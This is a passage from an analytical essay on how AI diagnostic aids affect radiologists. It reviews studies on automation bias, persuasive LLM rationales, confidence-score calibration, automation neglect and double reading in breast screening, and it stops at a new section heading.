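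Heatmaps roughly halved the errors, but they always came in the third session. By then the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice and had spent a session with an AI that was wrong in three cases out of ten, so they may have made fewer errors because they had become warier of it. The researchers could have separated this effect from that of the heatmaps by giving half of the radiologists the heatmaps in the second session. The benefit was also smaller in their statistical models than in the raw counts. For the cases where the AI came first, the models gave an odds ratio of 0.56, against about 0.38 from the table.

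Another reason for caution is that a heatmap shows where the AI's output came from, and in a misreading the place is usually right and the diagnosis wrong. A heatmap centred on the grey patch doesn't show whether the patch is a scar. The heatmap may have helped in this experiment because the researchers altered the category by hand. If they left the heatmap as the software produced it, a bright patch of colour could have appeared next to a reassuring number, and the mismatch would have been a clue. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap would be more likely to match the wrong diagnosis.

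The totals also combine minor errors with serious ones. Moving a mammogram from category 1 to 2 changes nothing for the woman, but moving it from 4 to 3 can delay a biopsy by months.

The two most experienced radiologists followed the wrong category in 18 of the 60 readings where it came first (30 per cent), and the two least experienced did so in 25 of 60 (42 per cent). With only two radiologists in each group, one unusually trusting person could account for the gap. Pesapane and colleagues treat the results as showing that wrong advice misleads radiologists, not as an estimate of how often it does so in a clinic, where an AI would be wrong far less than 30 per cent of the time.

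That difference in error rates matters because correct advice helps. On the unaltered cases, accuracy rose from 86.2 per cent unaided to 90.1 per cent with the AI and heatmaps. This gain of 3.9 points would offset a loss of about 17 points on the cases where the AI is wrong if the AI were wrong about 18 per cent of the time. This is a rough guide, since the gain and the loss may not measure the same thing, but it suggests that an AI whose categories are wrong one time in twenty could regularly mislead radiologists and still improve their average accuracy.

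### Good explanations for wrong answers

Language models can defend a diagnosis in fluent prose. A team at Seoul National University Hospital that included Jiyoung Song and Taehee Lee tested how this affects readers in a paper published in *Radiology* in August 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI and PET (a scan that uses a radioactive tracer), first without help and then with a model's suggested diagnosis and written rationale. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the cases came from a Korean teaching website and that readers chose from multiple-choice answers.

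In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in her chest wall that was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumour, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. The model's rationale, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality, described a well-defined nodule with strong, uneven enhancement between the pleura and the muscles of the ribs. A reader who checked this description against the scan would probably have found it accurate, because a solitary fibrous tumour can look like that too. The rationale listed features that fitted the model's diagnosis, but readers needed a feature that would rule out one of the two tumours.

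In another case, a diabetic man with a cough had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of five readers got it wrong on their own, and all five got it right after seeing the model's correct suggestion, whose rationale scored 5.

Across all the cases, a better rationale raised the odds that readers would accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 1.71) and lowered the odds that they would reject a right one (0.79). Expertise lowered the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (0.54), and so did the reader's own confidence (0.80). Suppose readers accept 30 in 100 wrong suggestions. A better rationale would raise that to about 42, and expertise would lower it to about 19. With both, readers would accept about 28, so expertise would roughly offset the better rationale.

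These findings are associations, because the Seoul team did not randomly assign good and bad rationales to the same wrong diagnosis. A model may write its most convincing rationales for its most plausible mistakes, in which case readers would have accepted some of those diagnoses without any rationale. A skin-image study that DHInsights describes comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanations. They often raised participants' confidence in a wrong answer even when the researchers had deliberately made them poor, though trained clinicians resisted this effect much better than other participants.

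The Seoul team used one model set-up that was usually right and another that was usually wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of each image and was right in 76 per cent of cases. The older GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in 27 per cent. AuntMinnie's summary attributes the improvement to the written descriptions. But the set-ups differed in both model and input, so we can't tell how many of GPT-4o's errors came from failing to extract findings from the image. The researchers would have had to give each model both kinds of input to find out.

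The low-accuracy set-up, which used GPT-4o, also made most of the wrong suggestions, about three-quarters of them if both set-ups made the same number overall. The results on accepting bad advice therefore mainly apply to one model that is now old.

A radiologist who writes a description for a model has already found the abnormality and chosen words for it. In a brain MRI study reported by AuntMinnie, 12 readers described 40 scans in writing, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from those descriptions alone. The model's accuracy closely followed the quality of the descriptions. A hospital using a model this way shouldn't count it as a second reader. If the radiologist doesn't mention a patch, the model can't consider it, and if she calls it "fibrous strands", the model will probably diagnose a scar.

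### A bare diagnosis, a list or an argument

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, who each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's advice either as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons (a differential diagnosis), or as a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

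In the sample case that the researchers print, the radiologist already knows from the text that scans showed a mass behind the eye and others in the liver. She only had to name the disease, so this was almost entirely a test of interpretation.

| What radiologists saw | Cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy against the control group | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong first diagnosis |
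|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer's group argues that seeing the reasoning lets a radiologist check it and reject it when it is flawed. The table only partly supports this, because when GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed its diagnosis about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone.

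Some of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on one more case when asked for step-by-step reasoning than when asked for a single diagnosis. One case is 5 points of a 20-case score, and radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so this case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups. The advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy on these was 94 per cent with reasoning, 96 per cent with the list, 90 per cent with one diagnosis and 78 per cent without AI. The researchers point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which the format could matter most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for correct advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The format may therefore help radiologists judge the advice, but by less than 12 points.

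The result for the list is more surprising, because doctors learn to write differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. That can explain only part of the problem, because in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list, and radiologists mostly still chose the first. The ranking may have swayed them. But GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in different formats, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without a list.

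The version of GPT-4 in the experiment dates from early 2024, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models. Radiologists rated the formats as about equally helpful, even though accuracy differed by format, so a hospital that picks a display by asking its radiologists which they like best may choose badly.

Spitzer's group compared advice with and without an argument, while the Seoul team compared weaker arguments with stronger ones. This difference may explain why Spitzer's result seems to conflict with the Seoul study, in which better arguments led readers to accept more wrong answers. Visual explanations carry a similar risk. In a trial led by Drew Prinster, readers trusted an AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray more quickly when it came with a box around the finding, whether or not the diagnosis was right, RSNA reported.

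### Confidence that rises faster than accuracy

Advice can influence a radiologist without changing her diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten Romanian radiology residents with 3 to 12 months of breast-imaging experience graded 223 breasts. Four weeks later they graded the same breasts again with software from the French company Gleamer, which marks suspicious areas and gives a level of suspicion. During this second reading, they could see their earlier grades and confidence scores.

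Readers changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7 per cent of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2 per cent. When confidence changed, it rose 372 times and fell 57 times. The share of readings with a confidence score of 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70 to 81 per cent, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6 to 47.6 per cent. In a prostate MRI study, *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, residents similarly gave higher likelihood scores with AI, but the categories they assigned didn't change significantly.

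The AI still helped with the cases that mattered most. The residents gave a 4 or 5 to 72 per cent of the breasts that the experts had graded 4 or 5 without the AI, and to 82 per cent with it, and they raised no more false alarms by the experts' standard. They changed category 216 times, moving closer to the experts in 131 cases and further away in 80.

The residents had to give a reason for each change. In 79 of the changes of category, they said that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, and in 70 they said that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. The reasons for the other 67 were unclear. The first kind of change corrects a missed finding, while the second replaces one interpretation with another. When the residents changed only their confidence, they gave trust in the AI as the reason in 83 per cent of cases.

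That trust was sometimes misplaced because the software had less information than the residents, which they could have known. It analysed only ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, while the residents also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin slices. When the AI found nothing, residents who changed the category usually deferred to it, lowering the category 67 times and raising it 12 times.

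The study has no control group that read the images twice without AI, so some of the extra confidence may come from seeing a case again. The reference standard is the opinion of two experts, without biopsy results.

### What could protect a radiologist from a wrong label

Pesapane's group recommends that radiologists read the image unaided and record their impression before seeing the AI's. Their experiment shows that this isn't enough. The radiologists gave up 61 correct first impressions, which the researchers must have recorded in order to count them. RT Medical argues that recording one's own hypothesis preserves confidence, which protected readers in the Seoul study. But confident readers may have resisted wrong suggestions because they knew the answer, and writing down a guess doesn't give anyone that knowledge.

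A firm first impression can also make readers reject good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly improved it when they saw them afterwards. The veterinary radiologists described earlier also rarely changed an answer once they had given it.

The record is still worth keeping, mainly because the department needs it to classify errors made with the AI's help. The workstation could prompt her for a reason whenever she changes her assessment, as the Romanian researchers did, and add an option for new evidence such as an older film. A department should first review changes based only on trust in the AI.

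The AI shouldn't receive the radiologist's first impression before it produces its own answer, because biased wording in a question can mislead language models too, according to RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*. Recording a radiologist's disagreements with the AI may also carry a legal risk. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported research suggesting that these doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A radiologist who worries about this may change a correct answer to match the AI's, so the hospital should tell her how it will use the record before it starts keeping one.

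The evidence on AI-generated differential diagnoses is mixed. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, a study of brain tumours, trainees included the right diagnosis in their top three 62.5 per cent of the time working alone and 81.1 per cent after seeing a model's suggestions. The second figure matched that of board-certified radiologists working without help. The accuracy of the trainees' first choice improved less, from 48.0 to 58.8 per cent. A model can add possibilities a trainee hadn't thought of, but Spitzer's experiment suggests that a ranked list may push radiologists towards whatever is at the top.

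The radiologist would probably do better to write her own short list of diagnoses before comparing it with the AI's. If the AI's top diagnosis isn't on her list, she has something specific to investigate. For each diagnosis, she should ask what she would expect to find if it were wrong. For the man with the cough, a scar should look the same on a film from three years ago, and a cancer probably would not. None of these studies tested this arrangement, or an unranked list, against the alternatives.

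Expertise has the most consistent support. More expert or experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in the Dratsch, Pesapane, Seoul and brain aneurysm studies. This supports sending doubtful cases to a specialist, but only indirectly, since none of these researchers tested referral. Even the most experienced readers in the Dratsch study graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The specialist should therefore give an opinion before seeing the AI's label or the first radiologist's conclusion, because the same wrong label could otherwise mislead both of them.

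A department can't refer every disagreement, so it could start with those that would change what happens to the patient. In the Romanian study, residents moved a breast's rating across the line between categories 3 and 4, where doctors begin to consider a biopsy, in 96 of 2,230 readings. Referring only those would mean about 4 readings in 100, compared with about 10 in 100 if every change of category were referred. This rule would miss a resident who kept a wrong category despite correct advice from the AI, so the department should also refer cases where the AI's assessment and the radiologist's final one fall on opposite sides of that line.

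## How far a confidence score should move the reader

Suppose the AI adds a number to its label for the man with the cough: "scar, low suspicion, 29". The 29 could be a reason to order a CT scan or to send him home, depending on what it measures.

### One number for two questions

A score can answer "is something there?" or "what is it?". An AI may be able to tell that the patch is a real abnormality, and not two ribs crossing, without being able to tell a scar from a cancer. The probability of cancer depends on both answers:

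P(cancer) = P(real abnormality) × P(cancer, if real)

The table gives three hypothetical places on a chest radiograph.

| Place | Real abnormality | Cancer, if real | Cancer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch behind the rib | 95% | 30% | 29% |
| Faint shadow near the heart | 30% | 95% | 29% |
| Dense spot with a sharp edge | 98% | 3% | 3% |

The first two places have the same overall score but need different checks. The patch behind the rib is almost certainly real, so the radiologist needs an older film, the man's history or a specialist's opinion to work out what it is. The shadow near the heart may be nothing, so she should look at it again or ask for a film from another angle. A CT scan would settle both questions, but she can't tell from a single score of 29 which cheaper check to try first.

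If the software gives each place a single overall score and marks only those scoring 10 or more, it leaves the dense spot unmarked, just as if it had found nothing there. A radiologist worried about the spot would benefit from knowing that it is real and probably harmless, but the display doesn't show this.

### What calibration means

If the AI's score is calibrated, about 29 per cent of the findings that score 29 are cancer. To check, the maker or the hospital groups past findings by score and compares each group with later test results. If 500 findings scored between 20 and 30, with an average of 25, about 125 should have turned out to be cancer. If only 40 did, the software overstated the risk about threefold in that range.

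A hospital needs to see both the calibration and the AUC of its software, because software can do well on one and badly on the other. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a programmer halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but a finding with a 60 per cent chance of being cancer would now score 30 per cent. In a clinic where 0.6 per cent of patients have cancer, software that gave every patient a score of 0.6 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help a reader tell which patients have cancer.

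The radiologist's certainty needs the same check. גואטה (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*, reported on a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in Israel. On difficult X-rays, the share of correct diagnoses fell to about 37 per cent, while the professionals' confidence stayed very high, at 80 per cent according to the headline. When a radiologist weighs her own "fairly sure" against the AI's 29, both may be badly calibrated.

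### What a mark and a silence are worth

Most software reduces its confidence score to a mark or no mark. Suppose one such program looks for lung cancer with a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent, and that 10,000 people have a chest X-ray in a screening clinic and another 10,000 in a specialist clinic.

| | Screening clinic | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Share with cancer | 0.6% | 20% |
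| Cancers marked | 51 of 60 | 1,700 of 2,000 |
| Healthy people marked | 1,988 of 9,940 | 1,600 of 8,000 |
| Chance of cancer after a mark | 2.5% | 52% |
| Chance of cancer after silence | 0.11% | 4.5% |

In the screening clinic, a mark raises the chance of cancer from 0.6 to 2.5 per cent, so 39 of every 40 marked people don't have it. If there is no mark, the chance falls to about 0.11 per cent. In the specialist clinic, a marked patient is slightly more likely than not to have cancer. An unmarked patient there still has a 4.5 per cent chance, which is higher than that of a marked patient in the screening clinic. A radiologist who works in both clinics therefore can't interpret a mark, or the lack of one, the same way in each.

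A numerical score has the same problem when it moves from one clinic to another. If sick and healthy patients look the same in both places, one can correct the score with odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new clinic ÷ odds of disease in the old clinic)

A score of 50 that is calibrated for the specialist clinic means the odds of disease are 1 to 1 for a patient there. The overall odds of disease are 0.25 in that clinic and about 0.006 in the screening clinic. Multiplying the 1 to 1 odds by 0.006/0.25 gives corrected odds of about 0.024 for the screening clinic, or a chance of about 2.4 per cent. The correction is only approximate, because patients in a specialist clinic often have larger tumours that are easier to detect.

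Suppose the radiologist, from her own reading of the film, puts the chance of cancer at 15 per cent. A mark is 4.25 times as likely in a patient with cancer as in one without (85 ÷ 20), so it multiplies her odds by 4.25 and raises the chance to 43 per cent. The absence of a mark lowers the chance from 15 per cent to about 3 per cent. That is still five times the average in the screening clinic, so a missing mark is a poor reason to delete the patch from her report.

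This calculation assumes that the AI's evidence is independent of hers. But both have analysed the same film, and the density that worried her may also have triggered the mark. Suppose that among patches she finds this suspicious, the software marks 95 per cent of cancers and 60 per cent of scars. The mark is then only about 1.6 times as likely with a cancer as with a scar, so her estimate should rise from 15 to 22 per cent. Raising it to 43 per cent would count the same evidence twice.

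### An AI that beat most radiologists and did not help them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) reports an experiment on how radiologists adjust their assessments to an AI's confidence score. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and displayed a probability for each of several conditions.

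The radiologists worked under four set-ups: the X-ray alone, or the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each patient, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought each condition was and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital supplied the reference answers, and a condition counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50 per cent. The main analysis covered two broad conditions, airspace opacity (a pale area where there should be air) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

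The team used three designs because each has a weakness. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 different patients, 15 under each of four conditions, so memory could not affect the results. In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The effects were similar in all three designs.

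The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78 per cent of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's probability and the radiologist's own reached 0.88. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their estimates were 18 per cent closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took about 4 per cent longer. Seeing the clinical history cut their average error by 4 per cent.

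The average hides gains and losses. The AI helped when its probability was close to zero and when radiologists were unsure. It made things worse when its probability was in the middle of the range and when the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal's group explains this with a model of how a reader combines two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

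The strength of the evidence is the 4.25 or 1.6 from the earlier example. A reader who combined everything correctly would have b and d equal to 1 and would allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own. In the model that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87, so an AI result that should have multiplied the odds by 4.25 would multiply them by only about 1.5. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. The best-fitting model also assumed that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, and models that allowed for the overlap fitted much worse.

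The second error can push a reader in the wrong direction. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients have an opacity, the radiologist puts this patient's chance at 60 per cent, and the AI gives 30. Since 30 is above the average of 20, a reader who treats the AI's result as independent of her own reading will raise her estimate. But the AI normally gives a much higher probability to films that look this suspicious, so 30 is surprisingly low and she should lower her estimate. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although correct use of the AI would have lowered them.

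The researchers sorted readings by what a radiologist who ignored the overlap would do. The last column shows how much the AI changed her average error. Error is the gap between her probability and the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it averaged 0.22 over the whole experiment.

| A reader who ignores the overlap would | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
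| move the right way, and not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| move the right way, possibly too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| move the wrong way | 21.5% | +0.043 |

The gain in the first row and the losses in the other two cancel almost exactly when weighted by their shares. This explanation is less certain than the average result, because the sorting depends on a statistical estimate of how the reader should have moved and the team did not preregister this part of the analysis.

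The finding that radiologists underweight AI is compatible with the experiments in which wrong labels misled them, because a reader who gives the AI a quarter of its proper weight still moves towards a wrong answer. The studies of automation bias measured the harm in cases where the AI was wrong, while Agarwal's group compared the radiologists' response with the value of the AI's evidence over all cases and found that they usually gave it too little weight.

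### Giving cases to one reader or the other

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's probability with their own judgment, showing it to them in every case makes little sense. Agarwal and colleagues worked out from the AI's probability whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI should decide each case. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's nothing, and estimated from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed case. At that ratio, a radiologist should act once the probability passes one in three.

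For airspace opacity, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed opacity costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take up to half of the cases, mostly those where the AI's probability is uncertain, and should read most of them without seeing the AI's output. The AI would decide the rest alone, because radiologists who saw its confident "absent" results did worse than the AI by itself. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own, many more cases would go to a radiologist working with the AI, but the AI alone would still decide 21 per cent of cases even if a missed opacity cost $10,000.

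The main difficulty with this plan, as the researchers acknowledge, is that it considers one condition at a time. A chest X-ray can show dozens of things. If the AI alone rules out an opacity, someone still has to check the bones and the heart, so the hospital saves little of the radiologist's time. The radiologist may also see an opacity that the AI has already ruled out, and the hospital would need a rule for that. The plan fits better where doctors order an image to answer a single question.

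CheXpert dates from 2019, and a better AI would change how cases are divided between AI and radiologists. The radiologists had seen only 50 practice examples, and the researchers think more training or experience might correct their errors. The evidence is strongest on detecting a finding, since the two main conditions are broad. Identifying the finding depends more on the patient's history, which the AI lacked and which did help the radiologists. For example, history can help distinguish whether an opacity is fluid, pus or blood.

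A hospital that wants to give the AI only to the radiologists who benefit from it may have trouble identifying them. Yu and colleagues (2024) analyzed the same data, which the team has released as Collab-CXR, and could not predict the effect of AI assistance from a radiologist's characteristics or unassisted accuracy, as Agarwal and colleagues report. Experienced readers resisted wrong labels better in several of the studies described earlier, but they may not benefit more from AI overall, because a reader can also ignore correct advice.

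### Stated confidence that means nothing

In Agarwal's experiment, the AI's probabilities were informative, but Drew Prinster's team at Johns Hopkins University varied the confidence score at random. According to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant called ChestAId. They opened each X-ray first and asked for the advice when they were ready.

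For each physician, six of the eight pieces of advice were right and two were wrong. Each piece came with a stated confidence drawn at random from 65 to 94 per cent. The third variable was the type of explanation. Half of the design used "local" explanations, which put a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and the other half used "global" ones, which showed a typical example of the disease from another patient.

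| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a box | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Accuracy with an example image | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. The small difference when the advice was wrong could easily be due to chance. As with Dratsch's figures, the gap between results with right and wrong advice doesn't measure the harm on its own.

The stated confidence had no significant effect on the physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses or on how useful they found the advice. Its effect on accuracy depended on their specialty. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with a box than with an example image only if the stated confidence was low, while doctors from emergency and internal medicine did better with the box only if it was high. The researchers suggest that radiologists are especially sceptical of an example image with low confidence,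 and that the other doctors are especially swayed by a box with high confidence.

A hospital can learn only a little about calibrated scores from this experiment. Stated confidence averaged about 80 per cent and the advice was right 75 per cent of the time, so the scores were roughly right overall. But advice with a score of 85 was no more likely to be correct than advice with a score of 70, so a physician lost nothing by ignoring the score. The experiment also could not fully separate the effect of the score from the effect of the visual explanations, because the researchers drew tighter boxes and chose clearer example images when the stated confidence was high.

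### Language models that are sure and wrong

General-purpose models can also state their confidence in a diagnosis, in words or as a number. The second version of Radiology's Last Exam, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and asks each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 4, with "I don't know" as a permitted answer. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro had scored 51 per cent on their original 50 cases, well above GPT-5 but still well below radiologists.

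*AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, an article in The Decoder, describes a test that gives full points for a correct answer with high confidence, deducts the same number for a wrong one, and gives zero for "I don't know". Out of a maximum of 2,000 points, or 10 per case, radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to the radiologists', and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at handing over cases it could not solve. Some of these companies have since released newer models.

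A model that answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets half of them right scores zero. If it could recognise 60 of its 100 errors and answer "I don't know" to those cases instead, it would score 600 without getting any more cases right. Several models would have scored much higher by answering less often. The open and medically trained models did worst in this respect, attempting nearly every case.

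This scoring rule suits an exam better than a clinic. When the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one, a confident answer raises the expected score only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. A model that puts the chance of lung cancer at 40 per cent does best on the test by answering "I don't know", but a radiologist with the same estimate should report a possible cancer and recommend a CT scan. Because each final diagnosis gets a single mark, a model that never found the abnormality also scores the same as one that found it and gave it the wrong name. The team has announced an error taxonomy for its full publication, which could separate these two errors.

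Stated confidence is a poor way to decide which cases a model can handle without a radiologist. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of brain MRI, cites audits in which models gave their wrong answers an average confidence of 0.82 to 0.97. If a hospital let a model handle every case it rated at 0.8 or above, many of those errors would get through. Measuring confidence differently might not fix this. The study also cites a comparison of nine ways of doing so, covering five models and three sets of questions about medical images. The methods differed most at the high-confidence end, where a clinician would be most likely to act.

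Some models fail to detect that they have no medical image to interpret. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the mammogram with a blank picture, an unrelated photo or nothing at all, and gave the models a "none of the above" option. When asked for a BI-RADS category, only InternVL and Qwen switched to that option in most cases. Lingshu did so only for the unrelated photo, and MedGemma hardly ever did. Qwen chose the option with a confidence near 100, and InternVL sometimes chose it with a confidence near 0. A radiologist could not tell from either number whether the model had analysed her patient's image, so the software around the model has to check that separately.

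### A display with two scores

A display based on the distinction between missed and misread findings would show the answers to the two questions at different times. For the man with the cough, it might work like this.

| When | What the screen shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the radiologist saves her own search | The place, and the chance that something real is there | "Left upper zone: 95 in 100 such marks are real" |
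| After she writes her diagnosis | The chance of each diagnosis, if it is real | "Scar 55, cancer 30, infection 15" |
| If there is no mark, after her search | The chance of the target disease that remains | "Cancer in about 11 of 10,000 unmarked films in this clinic" |

The confidence scores would have to be calibrated for the hospital's own patients. The system has to withhold the score for an unmarked film until the radiologist has finished reading it, since the absence of marks can already shorten her search and a reassuring number might shorten it further.

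The two scores should probably also move her by different amounts. If the AI marks a patch that she never noticed, its evidence overlaps little with hers, so she should take a high score nearly at face value. If she has already studied the patch and called it a scar, the AI's diagnosis rests largely on features she has weighed herself, so its score should move her less, unless the AI has used something she did not, such as an older film. This follows from how overlapping evidence combines, but neither Agarwal's experiment nor Prinster's tested it, because both gave readers a single probability for each condition or diagnosis.

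Some radiologists want confidence scores. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI on chest X-rays every day, and 10 AI experts. One radiologist called heatmaps and confidence levels the most useful information, and another trusted the AI more when it showed confidence levels. But the interviewers had asked about both features and didn't show anyone a display. The radiologists' preference for scores also isn't evidence that scores improve their readings.

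In the same interviews, one radiologist asked designers not to "clutter the screen with too much info", which is a reason for caution about showing two scores. The average participant read about 31 chest X-rays a day, and two probabilities and a list of diagnoses for every mark would add many numbers to that work. Several participants used a simpler guide. They had learned which findings their software often got wrong, and they checked those again. A display could show that record directly by giving, for each type of finding, the share of past marks that proved correct.

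To test the idea, researchers could randomly assign radiologists to see one combined score or two separate ones on the same images, and count missed and misread findings separately. Some cases should have high certainty that something is there and low certainty about what it is, and others the reverse, because the two displays would hardly differ when the scores agree. The researchers should also ask radiologists for their own probability estimates before and after each score appears, as Agarwal's team did, to see whether those estimates change more for findings they had overlooked.

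Until someone runs such a test, a hospital can ask the maker which of the two things the score measures and which population the maker calibrated it on. If the maker can't answer, the hospital would do better to hide the number and show only the mark, because a radiologist who sees "29" will tend to read it as a 29 per cent chance of cancer.

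## Second readers and arbitration

A second reader should mainly help catch missed findings, and arbitration should mainly help correct misread ones. A second radiologist reading a man's chest X-ray may notice a patch that the first one overlooked. If one calls the patch a scar and the other wants a CT scan, an arbitrator has to decide between them, and already knows where to look.

Breast screening is the best test of this idea because many European programmes have two people read every mammogram and later learn which women developed cancer.

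### What a second human reader adds

A Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, covers 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read without knowing each other's opinion. The first radiologists recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second radiologists recalled another 612, finding 82 more cancers (a 13 per cent increase) and adding 530 false alarms (a 23 per cent increase).

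The first reader may have noticed some of the 82 cancers and silently judged them harmless, so they were not necessarily all missed findings. In Norway, according to *Screening-detected breast cancers*, the two readers disagreed about 24 per cent of the women whose cancers the programme found (1,326 of 5,611). A quarter of the cancers they disagreed about appeared only as tiny specks of calcium, compared with 18 per cent of the cancers that both readers flagged. Such specks are easy to overlook and hard to judge, so either kind of error could explain the disagreement.

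The choice of second reader also matters. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists formed pairs, and second readers found 37 cancers that the first readers had passed. Two breast specialists found 25 of them. If all eight had read equally often and equally well, the two would have found about nine. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review*, came to a similar conclusion about radiology in general. Across 46 studies, the share of examinations with a discrepancy ranged from 0.4 to 22 per cent, and reports changed most often when a subspecialist did the second reading. A subspecialist's advantage is partly knowledge, so some of those changes probably corrected misread findings.

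AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* describes a study, led by Nuala Healy, of how a Dublin centre settled disagreements between readers. The study covered 187,333 screenings between 2010 and 2014. The two readers disagreed about 1.3 per cent of the women, and a group of three to five radiologists, sometimes including the original readers, decided whether to refer them. The group referred 40 per cent, and 108 of the women had cancer, accounting for 9.4 per cent of all the cancers found.

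Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the 'single-reader paradigm'* reports that 2,565 women were discussed, so the group spared roughly 1,500 of them further tests. Of 1,285 women who came back for their next screen, 12 had a cancer where the readers had originally disagreed. The group therefore missed at least one possible cancer for every nine it caught. The true rate is probably higher, because the centre kept poor records of interval cancers. A unit in Northern Ireland had a similar pattern. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in the *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reported that its consensus meetings recalled 312 of 815 women (38 per cent) and that 40 of them had cancer.

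The Norwegian panels dismissed 40,312 screenings, and doctors later diagnosed interval cancers after 117 of them, or about 3 in 1,000. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites reviews in which only 20 to 25 per cent of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, even to reviewers who knew the outcome, so a cancer that appears after a dismissal does not always mean the panel made an error. But it also cites two studies in which interval cancers were more common after a consensus dismissal than after two normal readings, so at least some of the dismissed findings were probably real abnormalities.

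### When the second reader can see the first reader's marks

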